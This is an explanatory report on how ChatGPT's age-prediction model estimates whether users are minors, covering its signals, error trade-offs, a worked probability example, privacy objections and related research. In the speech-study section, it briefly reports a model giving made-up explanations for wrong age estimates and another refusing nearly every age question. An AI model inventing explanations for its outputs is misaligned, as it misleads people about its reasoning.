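# How ChatGPT's age-prediction model infers that a user is a minor

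## Why ChatGPT estimates users' ages

Age prediction is OpenAI's name for a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account holder is under 18. OpenAI has run it on consumer accounts since January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement, describes the task as estimating whether an account "likely belongs to someone under 18". The model gives no exact age, and the difference between 14 and 17, or between 19 and 60, does not matter for this task. Because the only cutoff is 18, the model also does not single out children under 13, OpenAI's minimum age for using ChatGPT.

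When ChatGPT estimates that a user is under 18, it turns on teen protections, a set of content limits and other settings. OpenAI has published the kinds of signals used in the estimate, such as the account's age and the hours when the user is active. It has not published the model's design, the weight of each signal, or the probability threshold for treating an account as a minor's.

### Asking, verifying and inferring

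A company can ask users their age, require proof of it, or infer it from data it already holds. Together, these methods are called age assurance. OpenAI staff explained them to internet-safety representatives from eleven European countries in April 2026. The notes of that briefing, Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with OpenAI* (2026), call the three methods age declaration, age verification and age prediction.

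Entering a date of birth takes a few seconds, but nobody checks it. A 15-year-old who wants the adult version of a service can enter an earlier year, so the method works well only for teenagers who tell the truth.

Verification requires a photo of a government ID, a live selfie, or both. It is much harder to fool, but it mostly burdens people who have done nothing to attract suspicion, because a service that wants proof that no user is a minor has to get it from every adult. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, concedes that asking for an ID is "a privacy compromise for adults" but argues that it is a worthwhile tradeoff in some cases or countries.

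Inferring age doesn't require users to fill in a form or find a document, which makes it attractive for a service with hundreds of millions of users. But OpenAI has to analyse how people, including adults, use ChatGPT, and the result is only a probability. According to *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a page in OpenAI's help centre, the company stops running the prediction on an account once its holder has verified their age, if verification is available for that account. This is the only way for a user to avoid the prediction, and verification is also intrusive.

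ChatGPT combines all three methods. The stated age is one of the signals that feed the prediction, but the prediction can overrule it, so an account can get teen protections even if its holder gave an adult's date of birth at sign-up. Adults whom the model gets wrong can then correct the error by verifying their age. OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026), a policy paper for European lawmakers, proposes that age checks might also draw on operating systems and app stores where possible.

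### Missed minors and misclassified adults

The model can misclassify users in two ways. One is a missed minor, or false negative, in which the system treats a user under 18 as an adult. For example, if a 16-year-old gave a false birth year at sign-up and uses ChatGPT much as an office worker would, the model might classify the account as an adult's, and the teen protections would stay off.

A misclassified adult, or false positive, is a user aged 18 or over whom the system treats as a minor. For example, a 24-year-old trainee teacher might ask for help with school algebra every afternoon. If the model classifies the account as a minor's, the trainee gets the teenage version of ChatGPT until they prove their age.

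If OpenAI requires less evidence before treating an account as a minor's, it will miss fewer minors but misclassify more adults. Requiring more evidence has the opposite effect. Better signals can reduce both errors at once. Complaints alone would underrepresent missed minors, because a misclassified adult runs into a restriction and has a reason to complain, while a missed minor sees nothing unusual and may be content.

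Even a small error rate would reach a great many people. OpenAI's staff put ChatGPT's audience at around 900 million weekly users at the April briefing. If the system were wrong about one user in a hundred, nine million people would be in the wrong group. (The one in a hundred is there for the arithmetic. Nobody measured it.)

### What OpenAI wants from the estimate

OpenAI says it estimates users' ages to give teenagers safeguards suited to their age and, in the words of the January announcement, to "treat adults like adults". If the model misses a minor, that user goes without the safeguards, while an adult it mistakes for a minor loses freedom meant for adults.

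Without some idea of a user's age, OpenAI would have to apply the same rules to everyone, and those rules would be too strict for some adults or too loose for some children. Altman gives the example of a user who wants help with a short story that depicts a suicide. He writes that the model should help an adult with the story but should not discuss suicide or self-harm with a teenager, even in creative writing.

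The more the adult version of ChatGPT differs from the teenage one, the more harm each mistake in estimating age does. OpenAI planned to widen that difference with an adult mode for erotic conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* calls age verification a necessary first step towards opening restricted content to adults. A second trade report, *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content*, says the launch of adult mode depends on the prediction model proving effective.

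OpenAI also uses the estimate to decide who sees ads. According to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), when OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026, it excluded users who say they are under 18 and users it predicts are under 18. Protecting teenagers from ads is reasonable, but the policy also means that OpenAI cannot show ads to adults on plans with ads if it misclassifies them as minors. The company therefore has a commercial reason, as well as its stated one, to limit these errors.

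### From stated age to age prediction

Before 2026, OpenAI relied on the age users gave at sign-up. Teenagers who gave an age under 18 automatically received extra safeguards, but those who falsely claimed to be adults did not.

Pressure on OpenAI to do more grew in 2025. By September it faced a civil lawsuit over the suicide of a 16-year-old boy in California who had talked with ChatGPT for months. Il Sole 24 Ore's *ChatGPT prepares to predict user age so OpenAI separates adults and minors* suggests that age prediction may be a direct response to such cases and to the legal and regulatory pressure around them. Parker (2025), in *ChatGPT for teens is coming. Here's what to know*, discussed the plan in the context of reports about ChatGPT users in mental health crises, and SQ Magazine mentions a US Senate hearing on the dangers of AI chatbots. By the end of the year, OpenAI had faced seven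 lawsuits alleging psychological harm, as Panzer (2026) noted in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*. OpenAI's own announcements of the plan mention conversations with experts, advocacy groups and policymakers, but no lawsuits. The timing makes it likely that the plan was a response to this pressure, but that is an outside interpretation.

OpenAI published the plan in two posts on September 16, 2025. In one, Altman set out three principles and admitted that they conflict. The first is privacy. He wants conversations with an AI to have legal protection like that given to conversations with a doctor or a lawyer. The second is freedom for adults to use the product as they like within broad safety limits. The third is protecting teenagers, and he wrote, "We prioritize safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teens".

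OpenAI's ranking of safety above privacy and freedom is meant to apply only to teenagers. But OpenAI has to examine everyone's accounts to find the teenagers. The ranking therefore burdens adults too, which is why Altman had to defend asking for ID.

In the companion post, *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI said it would build a system to tell whether a user is over or under 18. If the system was not confident or had incomplete information, it would default to the under-18 version of ChatGPT. Adults would get ways to prove their age. OpenAI acknowledged that "even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age". In the meantime, it recommended parental controls, which let a parent link their account to a teenager's, as the most reliable tool for families. These controls arrived at the end of the month. Vaishnavi J (2025), in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission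 for OpenAI and Its Peers*, counted three OpenAI posts on teenagers in two weeks. In October, OpenAI assembled a council of eight experts on AI and mental health.

The rollout began on consumer plans on January 20, 2026. The design closely followed the September plan, including the default for uncertain cases. Adults placed in the wrong group could verify their age with a selfie through an outside company, Persona. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) compared the general method to the system YouTube was already using on accounts without a verified age.

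OpenAI delayed age prediction in the EU to allow for regional requirements, promising in January that it would follow "in the coming weeks". At the April briefing, its staff told the European representatives that the feature was still not available in the EU but soon would be. In May, OpenAI again promised it "soon" in its European blueprint, where it also urged European lawmakers to support age prediction and to require a protective default wherever a provider cannot tell a user's age with enough confidence.

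The exact date of the EU launch is unclear, and OpenAI's release notes have no entry for it up to October 30, 2026. The best evidence that it has happened is in the help centre, where OpenAI had added rules for Italy by November. Users there may have to supply both a selfie and an ID, and those who verify are exempt from further age prediction. The exemption would be pointless if the model did not run on Italian accounts. This places the launch, at least in Italy, between May and November 2026. At the end of August, the EU also placed ChatGPT under its strictest digital safety rules, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026).

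On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which combines the teen protections with study features for ages 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users go into the new version automatically if they state an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. They don't have to open a new account or change a setting. Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reported that the rollout was global and that OpenAI expected to finish it within two weeks. The launch made the age estimate more consequential, because a misclassified adult now gets homework reminders and study tools as well as content limits.

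Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, had been working with OpenAI on a draft child-safety law for AI, whose first requirement was that providers know when a user is a minor. On October 7, in the first large outside test of the new version, the group's Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* used more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts with a parent linked, but no parent received an alert. Even a perfect age estimate would not have prevented this, because the protections themselves failed.

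The system developed between January and November, and OpenAI now tells users in its November help centre text that an age prediction can change over time. An account that has had the adult version for months may move into ChatGPT for Teens after an updated estimate. The user then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. In the meantime, the account stays active with the teen protections on.

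## The signals the model combines

In its January 2026 announcement, OpenAI named four signals: the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is typically active, and "usage patterns over time". It introduced the list with the word "including", so there may be others. OpenAI had named no signals in its September 2025 plan, and Altman had written only that the system would estimate age from "how people use ChatGPT".

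OpenAI says the model combines account-level and behavioural signals. The account-level signals presumably include stated age and account age, which the model can use from the first day. Behavioural signals accumulate only as someone uses ChatGPT.

OpenAI has not explained why any of the four signals should help separate minors from adults, or for which users they are likely to produce wrong predictions. Explanations of both are inferred from ordinary facts about school, work and family life, and the model may weigh the signals quite differently than those explanations suggest.

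### Stated age

Users who state an age between 13 and 17 go straight into ChatGPT for Teens, so there is little left for the model to predict about them. Stated age matters more for users who say they are adults. Most of them are probably telling the truth, so a stated age of 45 should lower the estimated probability that the user is a minor.

A stated adult age should lower the model's estimate of the probability that a user is a minor, but how much depends on which ages teenagers choose when they lie. A 16-year-old who wants the adult version of ChatGPT only has to add two or three years to their age. If many teenagers do that, a stated age of 19 is weaker evidence of adulthood than a stated age of 45.

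This is hard on 18- and 19-year-olds who state their age truthfully, because a younger teenager who lies can give the same answer. Adults who mistyped their birth year at sign-up may also have trouble. ChatGPT's age setting shows only whether the account counts as under 18 or 18 and over, and according to OpenAI it does not let users edit their date of birth.

A prediction that a user is a minor can override an adult date of birth, since OpenAI treats the prediction as "an extra safety check". It is less clear whether an adult prediction can override a stated age under 18. OpenAI says on its help page that accounts leave the teenage version when ChatGPT "determines" that the holder is 18 or older, but not whether a new prediction alone is enough.

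### How long the account has existed

An old account is evidence of an adult because its holder has aged along with it. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, and OpenAI's minimum age is 13. Anyone who opened an account that month and obeyed the rule will be at least 17 by December 2026 and at least 18 a year later. The inference fails for children who signed up before turning 13, because they reach 18 later than this calculation implies.

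A new account is much weaker evidence, since people of any age can open one. It might still shift the estimate slightly towards a minor, because each year a new group of children turns 13 and can join. This signal could be misleading for adults such as a retired person trying ChatGPT for the first time or someone who deleted an account and later came back. An old account can also be misleading if a teenager takes over one that a parent or older sibling opened in 2023.

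Google uses the same signal. Vaishnavi J reported that in 2025 Google was testing models in the United States that estimate whether a user is under 18 from search history, YouTube viewing and account age.

### Times of day

Most teenagers spend weekday mornings and early afternoons in a classroom. If they use ChatGPT mainly outside lessons, their activity should rise in the late afternoon and evening, and be more spread out through the day at weekends. An office worker's activity is more likely to fall within working hours. To compare these patterns, the model would need local time, not just a timestamp. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, lists the dates and times of access and the user's time zone among the usage data the company collects.

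Many adults are also busy during school hours and free afterwards, so their hours of use reflect their job or course and are poor evidence of age. Teachers keep the same timetable as their pupils. A nurse who works nights may sleep through the morning and open ChatGPT at four in the afternoon, and an adult taking evening classes may do all their studying after dinner.

A home-schooled 15-year-old, or a pupil whose school allows ChatGPT in lessons, can use it during school hours and would then look like an adult.

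### Usage patterns over time

This is the vaguest item on the January list, and OpenAI has not defined it. It could cover how often someone uses ChatGPT, how long their sessions last, which features they use, or how these habits change over months. The company has the data for any of these. Its European policy lists the features people use, the actions they take, the types of content they view and the kind of device they have as data it collects.

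A long record of a user's activity could show the effect of the school calendar, which a single week would not. A pupil's use might climb before exams and drop in the summer holidays. But university students and their lecturers also have exams and long holidays, and nearly all of them are adults. A parent who uses their own account to help with homework would also produce a school-year pattern.

Shared family accounts are harder to classify. Suppose a mother uses an account for work in the morning and her 14-year-old son uses it for schoolwork in the evening. The model classifies the account as a whole, so either the son goes without teen protections or the mother gets study reminders and content limits. More data would not help, because the account's record mixes two people's activity, and OpenAI does not say that the model tries to separate them.

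### Conversation topics

By late November 2026, OpenAI's help page listed examples of what the system may look at: the "general topics you talk about", the times of day when a person uses ChatGPT, how and when they use the account, and how long the account has existed. Topics were not in the January announcement. Stated age is missing from the help page's examples, though OpenAI says elsewhere on the page that it may use the age associated with an account to decide who gets ChatGPT for Teens.

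The topics a user raises probably reveal more about age than hours of use do. Someone who asks about a chemistry test on Friday and a learner's permit is more likely to be 16 than someone who asks about a mortgage and a tax return. The model is most likely to mistake adults for minors if their work or family life involves teenagers, as with teachers, tutors, parents and writers of books for young people. It could also miss a teenager who is interested in the stock market.

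The January list of signals may have been incomplete from the start, and the evidence doesn't support the conclusion that OpenAI began using topics only later. In autumn 2025, TechRadar's *ChatGPT will guess if you’re a teen* already said that ChatGPT would comb through users' conversations. Flipped's *Your Data Has an Age*, a newsletter issue published the day after the January launch, listed the topics a user explores among the signals. Both are consistent with an incomplete list, but neither is strong evidence of how the model works.

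By August, the use of topics was widely reported. Constantin listed general topics among the signals, and ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026) mentioned users' "types of queries". So OpenAI's public description grew between January and November. It is unknown whether the model also changed. At launch, though, OpenAI said that running the model would show which signals improve accuracy and that it would keep refining the model.

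The word "general" suggests broad categories such as schoolwork or personal finance, but software still has to process the text of a conversation to categorize it. OpenAI has not said whether the age model processes messages directly or receives only topic labels from another system, a considerable difference for users who care about privacy.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI's European privacy policy gives an outer limit on the data that might go into the age estimate. It lists age estimation under a broad purpose that also covers legal compliance and user protection. For that purpose, OpenAI may process account information, user content, communications with the company, log data, usage data, device information, cookies, other information that users provide and information from other sources. User content includes prompts, uploaded files, images, audio, video and data from connected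 services.

The entry in OpenAI's policy covers a very wide range of data, but it does not list the signals the age model uses. The same entry covers keeping billing records and answering law enforcement requests, and OpenAI notes that the data used depend on the activity. Payment details, for instance, might help identify adults, but the policy does not show that the age model uses them.

Several other facts would help outsiders to judge the model, and OpenAI has published none of them:

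- The type of model. It could be a simple formula that adds up weighted signals or a large neural network that processes whole conversations.
- The training labels, meaning the ages that OpenAI treated as correct when it trained the model. Stated ages are plentiful but wrong for exactly the teenagers whom the system is supposed to find. Verified ages are more reliable, but people who verify are not a typical sample of users.
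- The weight of each signal. Without the weights, nobody outside the company can tell whether a late-night session matters a great deal or hardly at all.
- How much history the model needs. An account opened yesterday has a stated age and perhaps one conversation, but no usage pattern.
- How often OpenAI rescores accounts. Predictions can change over time, but the company doesn't say whether it updates them daily, monthly or after some event.
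- Whether deleted conversations and temporary chats count. OpenAI normally deletes temporary chats within 30 days, which would leave time to extract a topic from them.

The training labels may matter most. If OpenAI relies on verification results to improve the model, the model will learn mostly from adults it misclassified as minors, because minors it misclassified as adults have little reason to come forward. This is speculation about how OpenAI trains the model, but any system corrected this way would have the same problem.

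The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* (2026) noted in August that OpenAI had also not said how well the system performed in testing. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media and Josh Golin of Fairplay, another children's advocacy group, questioned the age-estimation system, according to Constantin.

### A worked example

None of the signals is decisive, so the model has to combine them. OpenAI has not published its method, but standard probability theory shows how several weak signals can together provide stronger evidence. The numbers in this example are invented.

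The base rate is the share of all users who are under 18. If it is 10%, there is one minor for every nine adults, so the odds that a randomly chosen user is a minor are 1 to 9.

Each signal changes the odds by a factor called the likelihood ratio. This is the share of minors who show the signal divided by the share of adults who show it:

likelihood ratio = (share of minors with the signal) ÷ (share of adults with the signal)

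If 60% of minors are mainly active after school hours and 20% of adults are, the likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 20 = 3. A ratio above 1 raises the probability that the user is a minor, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. A signal with a ratio of 1 is useless, however common it is among minors, because it is equally common among adults.

The signals can be combined by multiplying the starting odds by each ratio in turn. For example, a user might state an age of 19, be active after school hours, ask about homework and have a new account.

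| Signal | Minors who show it | Adults who show it | Likelihood ratio | Odds after this signal | Probability of being a minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| States age 19 | 3% | 6% | 0.5 | 1 to 18 | 5% |
| Active after school hours | 60% | 20% | 3 | 1 to 6 | 14% |
| Homework topics | 60% | 15% | 4 | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| New account | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The four ratios multiply to 9, which turns the starting odds of 1 to 9 into even odds, or a probability of 50%.

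Counting people gives the same answer. In a population of one million users, 100,000 are minors and 900,000 are adults. If the signals are independent within each group, 0.324% of the minors and 0.036% of the adults show all four, which is 324 people in each group. A user who shows all four signals is therefore equally likely to be a minor or an adult.

Homework makes the largest difference in this example. Without that signal, the other three give odds of 1 to 4, or 20%. The estimated probability that a trainee teacher is a minor might therefore fall a long way if they stopped preparing lessons with ChatGPT. The result also depends on the share of users who are minors. If that share were 30% instead of 10%, the same four signals would give a probability of about 79%.

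Whether 50% is enough to turn on teen protections depends on OpenAI's undisclosed threshold.

### Why related signals overstate the evidence

The multiplication is correct only if the signals are independent within each group. For example, knowing that an adult asks about homework must not change the chance that they are active after school, and the same must hold for minors.

Treating homework questions and after-school use as independent signals is unrealistic, because people tend to ask about homework while doing it, usually after school. This is true of minors, but also of tutors, parents and adults in evening classes. The two signals partly measure the same thing, so multiplying their ratios counts the overlap twice.

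If the signals overlap, the earlier figures could stay the same while 75% of minors who ask about homework are active after school hours, compared with 60% of adults who ask about homework and 20% of adults in general. Once the model has taken homework into account, the hours of use would then add a ratio of only 75 ÷ 60 = 1.25, instead of the 3 used in the simple method.

The four ratios now multiply to 3.75 (0.5 × 4 × 1.25 × 1.5). The odds are 3.75 to 9, or a probability of about 29%. The simple method gave 50% for the same person, which was too high.

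Adding more signals of the same kind makes this worse. Suppose the system also counted questions about exams and gave them a ratio of 3. The simple method would raise the estimate from 50% to 75%, even if nearly everyone who asks about homework also asks about exams and the extra signal adds almost no information. The same error can also make a minor look like an adult. Activity during office hours, questions about spreadsheets and a long-standing account may all come from having an office job, so the method could greatly overstate the probability that a 17-year-old apprentice with such a job is an adult.

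Well-known methods can reduce this problem. Logistic regression, a common statistical method, adds up weighted signals but learns all the weights together, so it divides the weight between overlapping signals. More complex models can also learn combinations of signals, such as a user who asks about algebra but also about marking thirty exam papers. OpenAI probably uses something better than simple multiplication. But it has not disclosed the type of model or how often accounts scored at 50% belong to minors, so outsiders cannot check whether its probabilities are overconfident.

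### The objection to profiling everyone

At the invented base rate of 10% minors, nine out of ten people whose behaviour the model analyses are adults.

OpenAI told users about age prediction in an email on changes to its privacy policy. The forum post *ChatGPT will now predict your age based on how you interact* includes a copy. The announcement that the company would use age prediction "across our services" followed an item about syncing contacts. In a post with the same title on another forum, one user called protecting children "a good idea" but strongly opposed having an AI analyse them and use the analysis to change their experience. They said they would switch to a competitor. One user's post doesn't show how common this view is, but the objection is serious and would apply even if the model never made a mistake.

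In OpenAI's defence, it already holds most of this data, since it has to process messages to answer them and would log their times anyway. Estimating age from existing records arguably intrudes less than demanding an ID from every user. But the estimate is a new use of the data and produces new information about the person. Using conversation topics is especially awkward for OpenAI because its chief executive has compared talking to an AI with talking to a doctor or a lawyer.

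People who object can either email OpenAI's privacy team or verify their age, which ends the prediction but requires a selfie, an ID or both.

OpenAI invites users to object to age prediction by email but does not promise that an objection will stop it. Its European policy says it estimates age either because the law requires it or because of its "legitimate interests". European data protection law lets a company use personal data without consent for its legitimate interests, unless the person's own interests or rights outweigh them. Users in Europe have a clearer right to object, but only when OpenAI relies on legitimate interests. If European lawmakers made age prediction compulsory, OpenAI could rely on the legal requirement instead, and this right would no longer apply.

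OpenAI describes the setting that lets it use conversations to improve its models as a separate control and does not say that it affects age prediction, so turning it off does not replace objecting or verifying.

According to OpenAI, the age setting does not show the verification option for accounts that the company has already identified as 18 or older. Adults whom the model has classified correctly may therefore have no way to verify their age and end the profiling, as misclassified adults can.

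## What research shows about inferring age from behaviour and text

Researchers have tested age-inference systems on data similar to ChatGPT's, such as blog posts, chatbot-style conversations and recorded speech. The results show roughly how accurately a system can infer age and which users are hardest to classify. None of the published studies tested OpenAI's model, so they can't establish its error rate.

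Writing is by far the best-studied source of clues about a person's age. Researchers have much less evidence about the hours when people use a service or how long they have had an account, although OpenAI named both among its signals. YouTube and Meta already run models that use such data, but they have said more about how the models work than about how often the models are wrong.

### Blogs and tweets

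In 2006, Schler and colleagues studied how bloggers' writing varies with age. Their collection contained 8,240 blogs by people aged 13 to 17, 8,086 by people aged 23 to 27 and 2,994 by people aged 33 to 47, according to Bar-Ilan University's *The Blog Authorship Corpus*. Younger bloggers used more pronouns and more words of agreement and denial, while older ones used more prepositions and determiners. The researchers used differences in style and content to tell the teenagers from the oldest group with over 96% accuracy, but they often mistook members of the oldest group for people in their twenties.

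Later researchers also considered words missing from dictionaries, which teenage bloggers use more than adults do. *Predicting Age and Gender in Online Social Networks* reports that they could then identify the correct one of three age groups about 80% of the time. Always guessing the largest group in Schler's collection would be right only 43% of the time.

But none of the bloggers in that collection were aged 18 to 22, so a system could do very well on it without separating a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, which is the hardest part of OpenAI's task.

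For *How Old Do You Think I Am?* (2013), Nguyen, Gravel and colleagues had annotators assign ages and life stages to Twitter users, then tested whether software could predict a user's age group, life stage and exact age from their tweets. The software did better than human readers, but both had trouble with older users. Dong Nguyen told Time, in remarks that Hot Air (2013) reposted, that the features they studied change little after about age 30. On average, the language of a 13-year-old and an 18-year-old differs much more than that of a 40-year-old and a 50-year-old.

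This is encouraging for detecting teenagers, whose language changes quickly. But Nguyen's comparison covers five years, and a user who is nearly 18 is only a few months younger than the youngest adults.

### Language models and conversations

The early systems relied mostly on counts of words and stylistic features. A language model can also use the meaning of the text. For example, it might infer that someone choosing an outfit for the school prom is probably about 17, even if nothing in their writing style is typical of a teenager.

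Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) describe *Beyond Memorization* as the first comprehensive study of how well pretrained language models infer personal attributes from text. They found that the models could do this at a scale nobody had achieved before, and that anonymizing the text did not effectively prevent it. People can therefore reveal personal facts without stating them, which makes age prediction feasible and explains why some users find it intrusive.

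*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) is the study closest to ChatGPT's situation. It tested whether a system could tell from a conversation alone if the speaker was under 18. Its dataset contains 8,328 synthetic conversations in Chinese. About half were based on anonymized posts by people seeking psychological help, and the rest on the topics of school textbooks, adult courses and exams.

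In the training conversations, the speakers explicitly described their stage of life. The 1,665 test conversations contained no direct statement of age or stage, so the system had to use indirect clues such as a parent's rules, a school timetable or a work shift. Half of the test speakers were minors. The researchers deliberately made the adults hard to recognize, for example by including university students and young adults with worries much like teenagers'.

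Their best system put Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, through a fixed procedure:

1. Software collects information about the timing of the conversation, a set of rules and up to three similar conversations from the training data.
2. The model lists clues to the speaker's age and supports each direct clue with words from the conversation.
3. It checks whom each clue is about. A mother's remark about her son's exam, or an adult's memory of school, is no evidence that the speaker is a minor.
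4. It gives strong clues, such as a school assignment or a lasting adult responsibility, priority over weak ones such as emotional tone.
5. It returns a decision and a confidence score. If the evidence is insufficient, it does not classify the speaker as a minor, which is the opposite of OpenAI's stated default.

The third step deals directly with the teachers, tutors and parents whom a simple count of school topics would misclassify.

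Zhang and colleagues compared this system with three others. They report precision, the share of speakers classified as minors who were minors, and recall, the share of minors whom the system identified. The results below are averaged over three runs and converted into approximate numbers of people.

| System | Missed minors (of 833) | Misclassified adults (of 832) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
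| Older text classifier, trained for the task | 303 | 256 | 66% |
| Content-safety model, retrained for the task | 393 | 51 | 73% |
| Gemini with a detailed prompt only | 98 | 149 | 85% |
| Gemini with the full procedure | 80 | 52 | 92% |

Compared with the prompt alone, the full procedure cut the number of misclassified adults by about two thirds but the number of missed minors by only about a fifth. The retrained content-safety model was just as accurate with adults, but it missed nearly five times as many minors as the full procedure did. If a company published only its error rate for adults, a system that misses many minors could therefore look accurate.

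The researchers also removed the first step, so the model had no timing information, rules or similar cases. The number of missed minors fell from 80 to about 64, but the number of misclassified adults rose from 52 to about 118, which illustrates the trade-off between the two errors. The result doesn't show how much the timing information contributed, because the researchers removed all three together.

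People also found the task hard. Fifty adults aged 20 to 30 each read 40 of the test conversations, a selection with extra difficult cases, and classified 72.6% correctly. On the five conversations that the researchers had labelled as boundary cases, the readers were right 54.8% of the time, barely better than chance, though five conversations are too few for a precise estimate. The readers split 25 to 25 on two of the 40, which suggests that some conversations don't contain enough information to classify them.

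The 92% figure might be too low for real chatbot users, because most real adults are easier to recognize than those in the test and ChatGPT's model can also use account data. It might instead be too high, because synthetic speakers may give clearer clues than real people, who might use a chatbot only for recipes or code. In the half of the data based on textbooks and courses, the researchers derived the labels from the stage of education, so being at school and being a minor were almost the same thing. The test is therefore weak evidence about 18-year-olds who are still at school.

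The even split between minors and adults also makes the system look more useful than it would be on a service used mostly by adults. If the error rates stayed the same but only 10% of users were minors, a hypothetical figure, nearly four in ten of the users it classified as minors would be adults. Zhang and colleagues advise against using the result alone to trigger high-stakes automated actions, and they recommend human review and a way to appeal in uncertain cases.

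### Speech

Young children tend to talk to AI systems instead of typing. Stewart, Kraus and Casal (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, played recordings of children under 13 to three language models that accept audio. The models classified the child as over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses. Every model that gave an answer classified some children aged 5 to 11 as over 18, and every model sometimes classified the same recording as both under 13 and over 18.

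Some of the worst errors came from the software around the models. One program encoded the recordings twice without warning. The model that received them estimated that children aged 5 to 10 were in their thirties and forties, and produced made-up explanations for its answers. In another case, a new model replaced the one being tested and refused nearly every question about age.

OpenAI doesn't list voice among its examples of signals, so these error rates may not apply to ChatGPT. The software failures are more relevant because they could happen with any kind of data. Stewart and colleagues argue that a safety claim should be based on tests of the whole pipeline, from the recording to the final decision. By that standard, even an excellent test result from January 2026, when OpenAI began rolling out age prediction, would not prove that the system still worked after months of updates.

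### Times of use and account history

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Unpacking Age Assurance* (2026) lists login patterns and an email address linked to a workplace app or a mortgage lender among the data a service can use to infer age. These clues are plausible, but it is hard to find out how accurate they are.

The most direct assessment is *Age Assurance Online* (February 2026), a set of briefing slides from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University. It compares several ways to establish a user's age, and rates the accuracy of government IDs as "High" and that of behavioural signals as "Unknown". How well behavioural signals resist users who try to fool them is also unknown, although users can prevent a service from building up a profile by opening a new account or using privacy tools.

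According to the slides, behavioural signals also cannot provide a result for new users, who have no history. A teenager whom ChatGPT's model has correctly identified could exploit this by opening a new account with a false birth year.

A likely reason for the lack of research is that outsiders can't get the data. Anyone can collect public blogs and tweets, but only the company that runs a service has its login records. To measure accuracy, researchers would also need the users' true ages, which the company itself often doesn't know.

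### What YouTube and Meta have published

YouTube's age model resembles OpenAI's in several ways. According to YouTube, it estimates whether a US account holder is over or under 18 from signals such as the videos they search for, the categories they have watched and the age of the account. It does this regardless of the birthday in the account. YouTube also uses the model in other countries, including Australia, Brazil and the United Kingdom.

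YouTube has tried to reassure fans of Minecraft and Roblox by saying that its model does not judge an account by one type of video alone. It describes the signals but does not say how often they lead to a wrong answer. Android Authority reported that the system had wrongly caught "countless" accounts owned by adults, though that word is an impression rather than a measurement. It also quoted a Reddit user who had held a Google account for about 20 years but let young relatives watch their shows on it while babysitting them. The account's age suggests an adult, but its viewing history suggests a child.

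Meta has been more open about how it tests its model. According to Meta (2022), its "adult classifier" separates users aged 13 to 17 from those aged 18 and over. It learns from profile information, such as when a user created the account, and from interactions with other profiles and content.

To check the model's answers, Meta compares them with labels made by its staff. The staff review material likely to reveal age, such as birthday posts with identifying details removed, and judge whether each user is a teenager or an adult. Meta makes the comparison country by country and looks separately at newer users, since they have interacted with little content.

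This is a sensible way to test a model without asking everyone for an ID, and the separate check on new users addresses a known weakness. But people who post about their birthdays may be easier to classify than people who reveal little about themselves. Meta says it makes sure its test data are representative, but its post doesn't give the resulting accuracy, so outsiders can't judge how well the model works.

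Meta has since added AI that looks for visual clues to age, such as height and bone structure, in the photos and videos users post. The announcement again included no accuracy figures, according to eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data*.

A legal settlement may change this. In August 2026, Meta settled claims by US state attorneys general that it had harmed young people's mental health. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta's $18 billion settlement bets on AI* that Meta had a year to refine its approach and had agreed to regular outside audits of its age checks. Meta's clues to age on Instagram include the times of day when people log in.

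The settlement also allows Meta's system to misidentify as adults no more than 10% of users aged 16 to 17 and 3% of users aged 13 to 15, according to The Verge's *Meta agrees to heavy restrictions on teen users in major lawsuit settlement*. These errors are false positives in the settlement's terms, because identifying a user as an adult is the positive result. In OpenAI's system, the same errors would be false negatives, or missed minors.

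Meta has not yet shown that it can meet these limits. The limit for older teenagers is more than three times as high as the one for younger minors, which suggests that the parties expected older teenagers to be harder to identify. Both limits count only minors misclassified as adults, so Meta could meet them by requiring stronger evidence of adulthood, but it would then misclassify more adults as minors.

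### Australia's trial

The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025) reports on a large trial of age-assurance technology that the Australian government funded in 2025. One volume covers age inference, which it defines as drawing conclusions about age from facts other than a date of birth, an ID or a face. It concludes that age inference is "viable and effective in a variety of use cases" and faces no substantial technological obstacles in Australia.

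The finding supports systems such as OpenAI's less strongly than it seems to, because the evaluators did not test whether the products classified people correctly. They reviewed documents from nine providers, interviewed the providers and assessed accuracy "as claimed", without hands-on testing or accuracy checks using real or synthetic data.

The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part E*, a web summary of the same volume, claims that systems using language complexity, session timing or feature access could classify users as under 13 or under 18 "with high reliability". These are among the signals most similar to OpenAI's. The claim is hard to accept because, without any independent check of accuracy, it can only rest on what the providers told the evaluators.

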